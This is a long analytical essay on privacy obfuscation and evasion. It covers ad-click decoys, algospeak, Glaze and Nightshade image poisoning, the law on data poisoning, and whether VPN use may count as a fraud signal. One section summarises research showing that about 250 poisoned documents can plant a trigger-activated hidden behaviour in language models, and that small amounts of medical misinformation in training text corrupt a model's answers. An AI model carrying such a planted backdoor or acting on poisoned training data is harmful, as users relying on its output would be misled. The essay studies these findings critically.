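With AdNauseam's default settings, the user never sees the tracking ads, so she has no genuine clicks to hide. The tool's false clicks therefore mainly target the ad network's data and business. This makes it more aggressive than TrackMeNot, which hides searches its user really made.

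In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome Web Store, which had distributed most of the extension's roughly 50,000 recent copies. It also blocked manual installation and updates, which locked users out of their saved data. Google said that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and later that one extension should not both block and hide ads. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that resisting tracking is a clear purpose, and that most ad blockers do both without Google banning them. This makes Google's stated reasons hard to believe. Software that clicks on unseen ads costs advertisers money, which would have been a better reason for the ban, but Google denied that the clicking had led to it.

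In 2021 MIT Technology Review published a test by Nissenbaum and the media scholar Lee McGuigan. They placed Google ads on a test website and let AdNauseam click on them to see whether Google would charge for the clicks. It usually did, and the account that hosted the ads earned $100. InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* reports that AdNauseam's kind of clicking did not trigger Google's defences.

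Nissenbaum was testing her own extension, but Google's billing records are good evidence that the clicks counted. They don't show that the clicks spoiled anybody's profile, and Howe and Nissenbaum had earlier said that a proper evaluation would have to establish that as well. Google may also have improved its filters since then.

The test also shows that the advertiser pays for each false click, and that the website and Google share the money. AdNauseam might therefore increase Google's income until advertisers lose confidence in the clicks they buy.

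### The case against obfuscation

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said she was troubled by its dishonesty. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer in their book that most people accept some lies told to resist coercion or exploitation, so obfuscation needs a legitimate purpose, though that alone isn't enough to justify it. This is reasonable but settles little, because a user and the company running the search engine will disagree about what counts as exploitation. A simpler defence of TrackMeNot is that users never promise to be sincerely interested in everything they type into a search engine, and nobody is likely to come to harm by believing that they are. By contrast, someone who invents a salary on a loan application has usually vouched for the figure, and the lender may lose money by relying on it.

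The charge of waste is weaker. The two authors reply that TrackMeNot uses very little bandwidth compared with video, and that nobody calls it wasteful when a person searches for something silly. They accept that noise heavy enough to disable a service needs a very strong justification. Their reply works for TrackMeNot, but AdNauseam mainly wastes advertisers' money. Suppose a bakery pays 50 cents a click and has a budget of $20 a day. Forty false clicks use up the budget before any customer sees the ad, even though the bakery may never have tracked anyone itself.

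Critics accuse people who obfuscate of free riding, because they use free services that other people's data supports. Brunton and Nissenbaum see nothing wrong with this if the tool is freely available to everyone and doesn't leave people who don't use it worse off. TrackMeNot probably meets both conditions. AdNauseam is also free, but it leaves the bakery worse off. It may also harm a small website, because Google can suspend publishers whose ads attract invalid clicks. Howe and Nissenbaum respond that trackers have no right to the data, and that websites could carry ads that don't track people. That is a fair answer to an advertising network, but a baker who bought an ad through the only channel she knows has a stronger complaint.

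Brunton and Nissenbaum's best reply is that calling false data "pollution" assumes the database deserves protection, as a river does, and its owner has to show that. They accept that a public health database might qualify, in which case the person adding false data would have to justify doing so. An advertising profile has a much weaker claim to protection. But a user rarely knows what else a company does with her data. Search records can help correct spelling or track the spread of flu, and decoy searches might make them less useful for both.

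Advertising companies have also accused AdNauseam of click fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum point out that in the cases that have reached court, the people clicking intended to inflate someone's earnings, and AdNauseam's users don't intend that. They are right that motive separates AdNauseam's users from those people, but the bakery loses $20 either way.

People with power use obfuscation too. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a critical review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists pro-government Twitter bots that disrupted protests, car-sharing companies that placed fake orders with rivals, and a government agency that buried a court case in documents. These examples don't refute Brunton and Nissenbaum, who would condemn most of them for their purposes, but they do show that an operator that finds false data can't assume it came from a privacy protester, any more than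 it can assume an attack.

Even sympathetic writers see obfuscation as a stopgap. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, another review, calls the privacy that obfuscation provides second-best to rules and designs that make data use safe. Smart (2021) similarly argues in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* that people wouldn't need ways to fool face recognition where the law banned it.

### Protecting people from a system's effects

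Some people need protection from a system that holds no data about them. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers through a village, the residents suffer from the traffic even if none of them uses the app. They have nothing to opt out of, and stronger privacy protections wouldn't help.

Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, propose "protective optimization technologies" for such cases. They describe a system that receives inputs *x* and chooses settings *θ* to maximise its own gain *U*:

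*θ*\* = arg max *U*(*x*; *θ*).

The people the system affects can't change *U* or choose *θ*, but they may be able to change the inputs, *x*. A protective technology searches for changes to *x* that are feasible, take little effort or expense, and lead the system to choose settings with a higher social benefit, *B*(*θ*\*). The system still maximises its own gain, but with the changed inputs, doing so harms others less.

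Suppose the route through the village takes 10 minutes and the main road takes 12. If the residents persuade the council to install speed bumps that add 3 minutes to the village route, the app will send drivers back to the main road. Reporting a fake accident might have the same effect, but it would mislead every driver who relies on the report. The speed bumps really do slow the route, and the app measures that correctly. People can therefore change a system's inputs without deceiving anyone, and an honest change is easier to justify where one is available.

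The argument usefully corrects the view that a system's owner alone decides what counts as correct behaviour. Its weakness is that somebody also has to define *B*, which need not match the definition of social benefit built into the system. If the residents count only the traffic in their own village, the app may send drivers through the next one.

### Coded spelling

Social media users alter words to get past automatic moderation, such as by writing "le$bean" for "lesbian", a practice known as algospeak. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) reports that creators used such spellings on harmless subjects to avoid unjust penalties, although doing so often made their videos worse.

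News organisations do the same. Marzano, of the German broadcaster DW, says in the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation* that TikTok sometimes flags DW's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team replaces letters with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids substitute words because their meanings can be specific to one language or group.

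People also use coded spelling to spread harmful material. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who disguise banned terms in videos that promote eating disorders. When a platform bans the new spelling too, they invent another or switch to images and sounds that only insiders understand.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) analyses the choice facing a malicious user who wants a large audience. She must change her language enough to get past the filter, but not so much that her readers can't follow. Past a certain point, most of the public no longer understands most of the conversation. A message that is still spreading widely should therefore be readable by a human moderator, and probably by a modern language model that considers the whole post. This doesn't apply to a small group that wants only its own members to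 understand.

A journalist or a lesbian creator faces the same trade-off, so coded spelling is weak evidence of motive. It is good evidence that the writer expected the filter to flag the usual spelling. Whether she has defeated a control that protects other people depends on the decoded content of the post. A platform that penalises all coded spelling will punish many of the users whom its filter had already treated unfairly.

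### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists can alter their pictures to interfere with AI training. Researchers at the University of Chicago built Glaze, released in 2023, to stop image generators from learning to imitate an artist's style. The altered picture looks much like the original to people. The researchers evaluated Glaze partly by surveying more than 1,100 artists, and found that it disrupted over 92% of imitation attempts under normal conditions.

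The same group's Nightshade, released in 2024, alters pictures to harm models that train on them without permission. A model that learns from enough altered pictures of one subject starts to produce something else when a user asks for that subject. The researchers found that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. They proposed the tool as a last defence against companies that ignore opt-outs, and say its goal is to make unlicensed training more expensive than paying artists, not to break models.

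Artists have downloaded the two tools millions of times, but researchers have since found ways to counter both. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple, readily available techniques could defeat Glaze and similar protections against style imitation. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge and two other universities presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove the alteration. It also worked on some protections it had not been trained on. Its creators described the result as a warning to artists and a reason to build better defences.

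An artist who relies on these tools has the same problem as a customer who buys adversarial clothing. She has to alter a picture before she posts it, while a company can keep a copy and wait for software that removes the alteration. The tools may still discourage companies that don't want to go to that trouble, but they aren't a good reason to post work she would otherwise keep offline.

A company that uses LightShed to detect Nightshade in a picture learns that somebody didn't want the picture in a training set. It can leave the picture out, which respects that wish and protects the model. If it removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway, it knowingly overrides that wish.

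### Hidden behaviours in language models

Poisoning can also plant a behaviour that appears only when a user's text contains a particular trigger. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant such a behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

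This was surprising because many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays about the same as models grow, one person could write enough of them.

However, the planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish, and the study did not establish whether the result holds for much larger models or more dangerous behaviours. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and later training may remove the behaviour. The consequences were more worrying in a second study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors.

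### Self-defence or sabotage

An artist protecting her paintings and a stranger corrupting a medical chatbot are both poisoning data. Four criteria may help distinguish them: whose data it is, whether someone ignored an opt-out, who is harmed, and whether the person discloses the alteration.

| Case | Whose data? | Opt-out ignored? | Who bears the harm? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artist uses Nightshade on her own paintings and bars AI crawlers from her site | Her own | Yes, if a crawler copies them from there | The company and people who use its model | Yes, if she labels the pictures |
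| A user runs AdNauseam | Her own record of clicks, and through it the network's wider data | Usually, since the extension spares sites that promise to honour Do Not Track | Advertisers, including small ones | The tool is public, but each click looks real |
| A website sends decoy pages to crawlers that ignore its instructions | The website's | Yes | The crawler's operator | Yes, if the website announces the practice |
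| Someone puts false drug doses in a public encyclopaedia to mislead a chatbot | Everybody's | No | Readers and patients | No |
| Someone plants a hidden behaviour in a language model | Often their own web pages | Possibly | Anyone who uses the model | No |

Ownership of the data is a weak test by itself, because the person planting a hidden behaviour may have written every word of the 250 documents. Still, altering somebody else's data is usually worse, because its owner and readers have had no say in the change.

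A person whose opt-out was ignored has a real grievance and has already tried a gentler method. But altering a public file also affects people who have done nothing wrong, such as researchers with a legal right to copy it and companies that find a fan's repost on a site that allows crawlers. The best way to limit this is to put altered files only where crawlers that follow the site's instructions won't go. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in 2025, takes a similar approach. It wastes the time of crawlers that ignore a website's instructions by leading them into a maze of AI-generated pages, which Cloudflare says it fills with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

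Who bears the harm matters most. If a poisoned image generator draws a cat when a user asks for a dog, the user is annoyed and the company has to fix it. If a poisoned chatbot recommends the wrong dose, a patient may die, and the harm would be unjustified even if the developer had ignored an opt-out. The developer's size also matters, because a large company can afford to detect and discard altered pictures, while a small open-source project may have to abandon a model.

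Whether someone discloses that they have altered their data helps to show what they are trying to achieve. An artist who wants to keep her work out of a model still gets what she wants if the company sees a label and skips the picture, whereas someone planting a hidden behaviour needs the company to use the altered documents without noticing. A label makes it easier for a dishonest company to find the pictures and clean them, but LightShed can already find them without one. An artist who refuses to label her pictures isn't necessarily a saboteur, but if she hopes that companies will train on them, she is no longer just defending her work.

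By these criteria, using Nightshade on one's own labelled pictures is self-defence, and corrupting medical information is sabotage. AdNauseam falls between them because its users have a legitimate complaint against the ad networks, but advertisers bear much of the cost and may be unable to do anything about it.

AI developers have mostly treated poisoning as a security problem. OpenAI told Ars Technica in 2025 that it knew of efforts to disrupt AI crawlers and designed its systems to withstand them while respecting robots.txt. Anthropic described the 250 documents as something malicious actors might use, and argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers. Both positions are reasonable but incomplete. A company that obeys opt-outs will also collect less poisoned data, since much of it should be on pages its crawler never visits.

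### What computer-misuse law may forbid

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, might apply to a customer who sends pictures to an image recognition service. If she alters a picture so that the service misidentifies it, she is unlikely to have broken the Act, because she has neither bypassed an access barrier nor damaged anything. Other laws may still apply, as they would to someone who fools an identity check to claim benefits.

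Poisoning is riskier because the Act forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending information or code. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data". Siva Kumar and colleagues think that corrupting a system that learns from its users would probably qualify. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to make racist remarks in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

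When they wrote, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether merely breaking a computer policy or a website's terms of service could violate another part of the Act. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading, and it did, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court held that a police officer who took money to look something up in a police database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. This makes it harder to treat a breach of terms as hacking, but the Court left open whether breaking a written limit on access can ever violate the Act. The decision did not change the rule on damage.

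That rule could cover a surprisingly wide range of conduct. AdNauseam sends false information to make a network's data less accurate, which seems to impair the data's integrity. But so does giving a website a false birthday, and a court would probably hesitate to call that a federal crime. An artist has a further defence, because she sends nothing to the AI company. The company's crawler takes the picture from her own website. A prosecutor would have to show that she caused the transmission and intended the damage. That would be difficult if she used Glaze to protect her style, and easier if she used Nightshade and wrote online that she hoped to ruin the company's model.

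British law may be stricter about intention. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that impair a program or the reliability of data, and recklessness can be enough. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the act was unauthorised, which is hard when the company chose to copy a picture after the artist asked it not to.

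## Whether a statistically useful signal may be held against a person

Suppose an agency that pays unemployment benefit finds that claimants who use a VPN are more likely to be committing fraud. It receives 100,000 claims a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. A fifth of fraudulent claimants use a VPN, as do one in twenty honest claimants, so the likelihood ratio is 4. About 2% of claims made through a VPN are fraudulent, compared with 0.5% of all claims. Using a VPN is legal, and most claimants who use one are honest. The agency has to decide whether it may still count VPN use against a claimant.

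### The case for counting it

The agency has enough staff to review 1,000 claims a month. It could choose them at random or take them all from VPN users.

| Each month | Random choice | VPN users only |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 5 | 20 |
| Honest claimants reviewed | 995 | 980 |
| An honest VPN user's chance of a review | 1% | 20% |
| Any other honest claimant's chance of a review | 1% | 0% |

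If the agency ignores the signal, it misses 15 frauds a month that it could have caught. Some of that loss falls on taxpayers and on people whose names the fraudsters used. The staff would also review slightly more honest claimants, so ignoring the signal doesn't spare them as a group.

Defenders of the signal can add that people choose to use a VPN. A claimant can't change her age or race, but she can turn off a VPN, and if she knows that using one may lead to a review, she can decide whether her privacy is worth it. This argument is good when the choice is easy, but much weaker for a woman whose violent former husband knows how to trace her.

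Using a VPN could also be considered unfair to claimants who reveal their location, since they help the agency spot fraud and VPN users share the benefit without contributing. Critics of obfuscation make a similar complaint when they accuse its users of free riding. This might justify asking VPN users for something else, such as proof of address, but it doesn't justify suspicion, because contributing less to fraud detection isn't evidence of fraud.

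### "Nothing to hide"

A blunter argument is that honest people have nothing to hide, so they lose nothing when an agency watches them and have no good reason to avoid it. The law professor Daniel Solove answered this in a 2007 article, *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*. Because the crude version is easy to refute by asking the speaker for last year's credit card bills, Solove addressed a stronger one, that law-abiding people lose little when computers do most of the watching and few officials see the results, and that the security gains outweigh this loss.

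Solove replies that this version of the argument still treats privacy as hiding bad things. Much of the harm comes from what organisations do with information that is not embarrassing. They combine harmless facts into revealing ones, use data for purposes nobody agreed to, and keep people from seeing or correcting their own records. He compares this to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court arrests a man without telling him why.

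This explains why honest people use VPNs, but VPN use is still informative, because the agency's likelihood ratio of 4 already accounts for them. Solove's argument is more useful against adding points for VPN use to a secret score. If the agency did that, a claimant whose payments keep arriving late would be unable to find out that her VPN is the cause, or to explain why she uses it.

### When an inference becomes a penalty

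People may reasonably object when officials treat their use of a right as a sign of guilt. American law accepts that objection from defendants who stay silent at trial. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griffin v. California* (1965). Griffin was on trial for murder, and there was evidence that he had been with the victim in the alley where her body lay. He did not testify about whether he was guilty. The prosecutor told the jury that the dead woman couldn't tell her side and that the defendant wouldn't. The judge said jurors could treat his failure to explain facts he must have known as a sign that the evidence against him was true. They convicted him, and he was sentenced to death.

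The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It called commenting on a defendant's silence a penalty for using a constitutional privilege, and said the practice "cuts down on the privilege by making its assertion costly". It also pointed out that innocent defendants may stay silent because they are nervous, or because testifying could let the prosecution raise their past convictions.

Justice Stewart, one of two dissenters, argued that any pressure on Griffin came from his own choice not to testify, not from what the judge or prosecutor said about it. That is close to the argument that VPN users can always turn the VPN off. The majority's partial answer was that jurors may draw their own conclusions from a defendant's silence, but that it is quite different for a court to turn that silence into evidence. Similarly, a clerk may privately wonder why a claimant uses a VPN, but an agency that writes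 VPN use into its scoring software draws the same conclusion about every user, with official authority.

English law, by contrast, allows a defendant's silence to count against him. Under the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994*, a court may draw an inference when a defendant relies on a fact he failed to mention to the police, or when he stays silent at trial. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Adverse Inferences* advises prosecutors on when to ask for such an inference.

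The Act does seem to have made people use the right less. *Right of Silence*, a study by Bucke, Street and Brown for the British government, found that the share of suspects who refused to answer any police questions had fallen from 10% to 6%. The share who confessed hardly changed. The change can still help the police, because a suspect who gives an account early gives them something to check. But the fall in silence supports the *Griffin* majority's view that an inference can discourage people from using a right.

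The English rules include safeguards that an operator could learn from. Police must warn suspects that silence may harm their defence, and suspects at a police station must have had the chance to consult a lawyer. The fact a suspect left out must be one they could reasonably have mentioned at the time, and no court may convict on an inference from silence alone. An agency that secretly marks down VPN users would fail the English test as well as the American one, because it gives them no warning and no chance to explain, and has no other evidence that calls for an explanation.

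Neither rule applies directly to a benefits office. *Griffin* concerns criminal trials, and American courts allow inferences from silence in many civil cases. In *Wardlow*, the Supreme Court let police count running away from them towards reasonable suspicion. Even within criminal law the principle has weakened since 1965, according to *Is Silence Golden?*, an article in the Arizona Law Review. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a legal system can recognise evidence as informative and decide not to use it.

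### Judging one person by a statistic

Philosophers have a separate worry about this kind of evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with two versions of a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts would usually accept the witness's evidence but refuse to find against the company on its market share alone, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

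Philosophers have explained the difference in several ways. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual needs a suitable causal connection to the fact it supports. If the witness is right, the presence of a blue bus caused her testimony, whereas the company's market share would have been the same whichever bus was involved. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a guilty verdict requires knowledge, which a statistic can't provide because it doesn't rule out that this defendant is an exception.

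Enoch and his colleagues prefer a test they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. Their example is a stadium crowd of a thousand people, only ten of whom bought tickets. If a court convicts John of gatecrashing because 99% of the crowd did it, the verdict isn't sensitive, since the court would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket. A conviction based on a video of him climbing the fence would be sensitive, because there would probably be no such video if he had bought one.

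VPN use falls between the two categories. Unlike a company's market share, it is something the claimant did, and a fraudster may have done it because of the fraud. But the agency can't tell that fraudster from a woman who uses a VPN for everything. She would have used it whether or not her claim was honest, so a suspicion based on it isn't sensitive in her case.

Enoch and colleagues propose the test but deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. One system convicts only on evidence that satisfies philosophers, while the other is less philosophically respectable but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a fetish. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, also doubts that such philosophical objections lead directly to a rule against statistical proof. American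 courts have not been entirely consistent. In 1980, a Michigan appeals court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with its logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

In their view, the effect on people's incentives does justify caution. If John knows that the court will convict everyone in a crowd of mostly gatecrashers, he may as well climb the fence. The same reasoning shows why a review is easier to defend than a punishment. If the agency refused to pay anyone who used a VPN, a claimant who used one would lose the money whether she cheated or not, so the rule would give her no reason to be honest. If the agency only reviews her claim, she loses the money only if the review finds that she cheated, so she still has a reason to be honest.

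Enoch and colleagues also suggest that statistics may not be suspect at all in decisions about where to send resources or what precautions to take. Giving a case a second look is usually that kind of decision. The objection has little force against a review that only examines the case, but it does have force if the agency stops the payments before the review or leaves a permanent mark on the file of someone it has cleared.

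In the agency's case, refusing to pay would be wrong for a simpler reason, which is that 98% of the VPN users are honest. The philosophical objection matters more when a signal is strong. If 95% of VPN claims were fraudulent, an official might be tempted to skip the review, and an honest claimant would then need some protection against being treated as a fraud.

### Who bears the mistakes

The two ways of choosing claims put nearly the same number of honest people through a review, but they spread the reviews very differently among claimants. A claimant who always uses a VPN, claims every month and faces an independent 20% chance of a review each time has a 93% chance of at least one review in a year. If claims were chosen at random, her chance would be 11%.

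Acting on a generalization about a group may be wrong even when the statistics behind it are correct. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020) distinguishes thinking that something is likely from accepting it, which means treating it as true when deciding what to do. A well-known example involves the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a woman handed him her coat-check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the black men she saw there may well have been staff, but she could have recognised that and still asked before assuming he was. One such mistake may seem minor, but Bolinger argues that these mistakes keep happening to the same people, so the general practice does much more harm than any one error.

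Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong someone even if there is good statistical evidence for it and the believer never acts on it. One of her examples is a waiter who has evidence that black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular black customer will tip badly. In her view, the waiter owes that customer an apology for the belief itself.

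The reply is that VPN use, unlike race, is voluntary and has no comparable history of insult. The agency also doesn't have to believe that any claimant is a fraudster. It can treat fraud as 2% likely and check. Bolinger's distinction allows for that, and Basu's argument is mainly about beliefs that reduce a person to a group, so neither objection clearly rules out the review.

But institutions already treat some of the people with the best reasons to hide badly, including abuse survivors, exiled dissidents and residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* notes that some disabled people wear masks at demonstrations, and that companies now sell software designed to identify masked protesters. The introduction to a recent book by the law professor Jonathon Penney, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*,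 describes police drones in Chula Vista, California, which had flown about 20,000 times. A WIRED analysis found that poorer neighbourhoods there were more exposed to the drones, and some residents said they were afraid to use their backyards. If people who live under more surveillance do more to avoid it, a rule against evasion adds to the burden they already bear.

People in these groups are also victims of crime, so an operator doesn't necessarily help them by ignoring a signal. For example, the person using a VPN may be an abusive husband claiming benefits in his wife's name. The agency can't say which group its rule would hurt until it knows who its honest VPN users are, which is hard to find out when people are hiding. It could probably learn more from a refuge or an advice charity than from its own records.

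### Whether suspicion deters lawful behaviour

The remaining objection concerns people who never come under review. If officials treat a legal activity as suspicious, some people will avoid it, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Courts and scholars have long doubted that anyone could measure this effect. In 1978 the law professor Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early account of the theory, called its assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable". In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance partly because it considered the alleged harm too speculative.

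Later that year, Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA gave researchers an unusual chance to test the theory. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious after the disclosures. Penney chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also surveyed 415 internet users, who said they would be somewhat more likely to avoid these topics if they knew the government was watching.

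A simple comparison shows that average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures. That might only mean that interest was already declining, so Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error.

Here *Y* is the month's total views. β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden change that month, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make β₂ negative, and a lasting one should make β₃ negative too.

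The first estimate was a sudden drop of more than 30%. But two wars in Gaza had caused large jumps in views of the article on Hamas, so Penney excluded that article and repeated the analysis. He also compared the results with other groups of articles.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | −24% | Turned from growth to decline |
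| 30 on terrorism that users rated most sensitive | −26% | Turned from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | About −2%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Kept growing |

The contrast with infrastructure is persuasive, but the other comparisons are less clear. Much of the drop in the terrorism articles matched the general fall in Wikipedia's traffic, leaving roughly 10 percentage points that might be due to fear of surveillance. Penney writes that the 19% drop in the security articles was not statistically significant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. The drop lost significance only after he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's.

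Another problem is that Penney's article counts left out people reading on phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises his careful methods but notes that readers were moving from computers to phones at the time. In the same newspaper, *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2014) had reported that such statistics missed about a third of all views. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole did include phones, so the shift to phones may account for some of the difference between its growth and the terrorism articles' decline. A gradual shift wouldn't easily explain a sudden drop in June, though fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might explain part of it.

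The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some people stopped reading legal material, but poor evidence of how many. Penney acknowledges that he couldn't tell whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop, about 5%, in Google searches for sensitive terms.

A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by randomising who hears about surveillance. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, they randomly assigned whether a participant saw an account of how organisations collect and analyse people's data. Participants felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details when they had seen more of these accounts than usual. But people who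 saw more of them over the whole study were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. This suggests that participants were reacting to reminders rather than changing in a lasting way. The study measured how comfortable people felt, not what they did.

The experiment also found no evidence that the effect differed by sex, age or education. This is weak evidence against the claim that surveillance chills disadvantaged people most, although they may still be watched more. Other results are mixed. Festic and colleagues list a study of 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour, and a study of Facebook comments that found little sign of self-censorship in response to a German law against online hate speech.

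None of these studies tested a penalty for evasion, so applying them to the agency requires a further inference. The best support for it is a study by Rosso and colleagues, also on Festic's list, which found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, rose sharply after the Snowden disclosures. Some people evidently responded to surveillance by searching more privately instead of giving up. If agencies treat private tools as suspicious, those people lose that option, and more of them may stop looking up what they want to know.

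How people learn about the rule probably matters too. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a model of how people weigh speaking out against the risk of punishment, cites evidence that personal legal threats cause more self-censorship than a statute does. A letter telling a claimant that her VPN has triggered a review may deter her more than a line in the agency's published policy. The agency can't keep the rule secret to avoid this, because she would then have no chance to explain.

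*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that AI systems able to detect and punish every minor offence would chill democracy and social progress. This is plausible, since campaigners have often broken laws that later generations repealed, but it is hard to assess because studies so far have measured much milder surveillance.

The agency could reply that deterrence isn't always bad. Making VPNs less attractive to fraudsters is part of the rule's purpose, and an honest claimant loses little by turning off her VPN for ten minutes to file a claim. This argument is convincing if the rule applies only to the claim form, but not if the agency buys data about what claimants do elsewhere online, because they would then have to give up the VPN altogether to avoid suspicion.

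### When each argument succeeds

The case for counting evasion against someone depends on a measured difference between people who evade and people who don't, and on the lack of a better signal. If forty claims name the same bank account, reviewing those claims will find more fraud than reviewing VPN users and will bother very few honest people. The harm the system is meant to prevent must also be serious and fall on other people, so a shop trying to predict which customers will return their shoes can't justify much suspicion of anyone.

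Even an accurate statistical signal should not be held against a person when the consequence comes before anyone has checked the facts, when the person can't learn of the suspicion or answer it, or when the same people must repeatedly clear themselves for using a protection they need. The objection is much weaker when the evasion undermines a control that protects others. An employee who wipes an audit log can't complain that suspicion penalizes her for exercising a right, because she had no right to wipe it.

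Many cases fall between these, and the size of the burden may decide them. Suppose each fraud costs £1,000. Reviewing VPN users then saves the agency about £20,000 a month, or roughly £20 for every honest claimant it reviews. An honest claimant loses nothing when a clerk compares her address with the electoral register, but a two-week delay could cost her far more than £20 if it makes her miss her rent. The same 2% chance of fraud can therefore justify the check without justifying the delay.

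## Choosing a response

The benefits agency could respond to the same 2% suspicion by checking an address or by withholding two weeks' benefits. An operator that finds signs of evasion can respond in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | Example | Burden on an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A guard lets a shopper in a scarf walk past | None |
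| Accept the gap in the data | An insurer prices a policy without a tracker | Perhaps a less accurate price |
| Offer another way to meet the same need | An airport officer checks a passport by eye | A few moments |
| Ask for more proof | A bank asks for a code as well as a password | Some trouble, and a lockout if she can't supply it |
| Send the case to a human reviewer | A clerk compares a claim with the electoral register | A stranger reads her file, and she may have to wait |
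| Refuse service | A website blocks every Tor user | She goes without, or gives up her protection |
| Report or stop the person | An officer detains a pedestrian | Lost time, embarrassment, perhaps an arrest |

Which responses burden a user most depends on the setting. A Tor user turned away by a news site misses an article, but if a benefits agency turns her away, she may be unable to pay her rent. A demand for documents may trouble her more than a review she never hears about.

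Offering an alternative to the AI system is often the best response, because the operator can then do its job without knowing why someone evaded the system. For example, once an airport officer has matched a traveller to her passport, it doesn't matter whether she avoided the camera on principle or because she hates being photographed.

### How strong a suspicion has to be

Let *p* be the probability that someone poses a threat, *C* the cost of acting against an innocent person, and *B* the benefit of acting against a real threat. The expected harm of acting is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected benefit is *pB*. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if

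*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*).

Doctors face the same problem when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, a doctor should give it whenever the chance of disease is above 10%, according to Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) in *How do physicians decide to treat*. *The threshold model revisited* attributes the classic version of this rule to Pauker and Kassirer.

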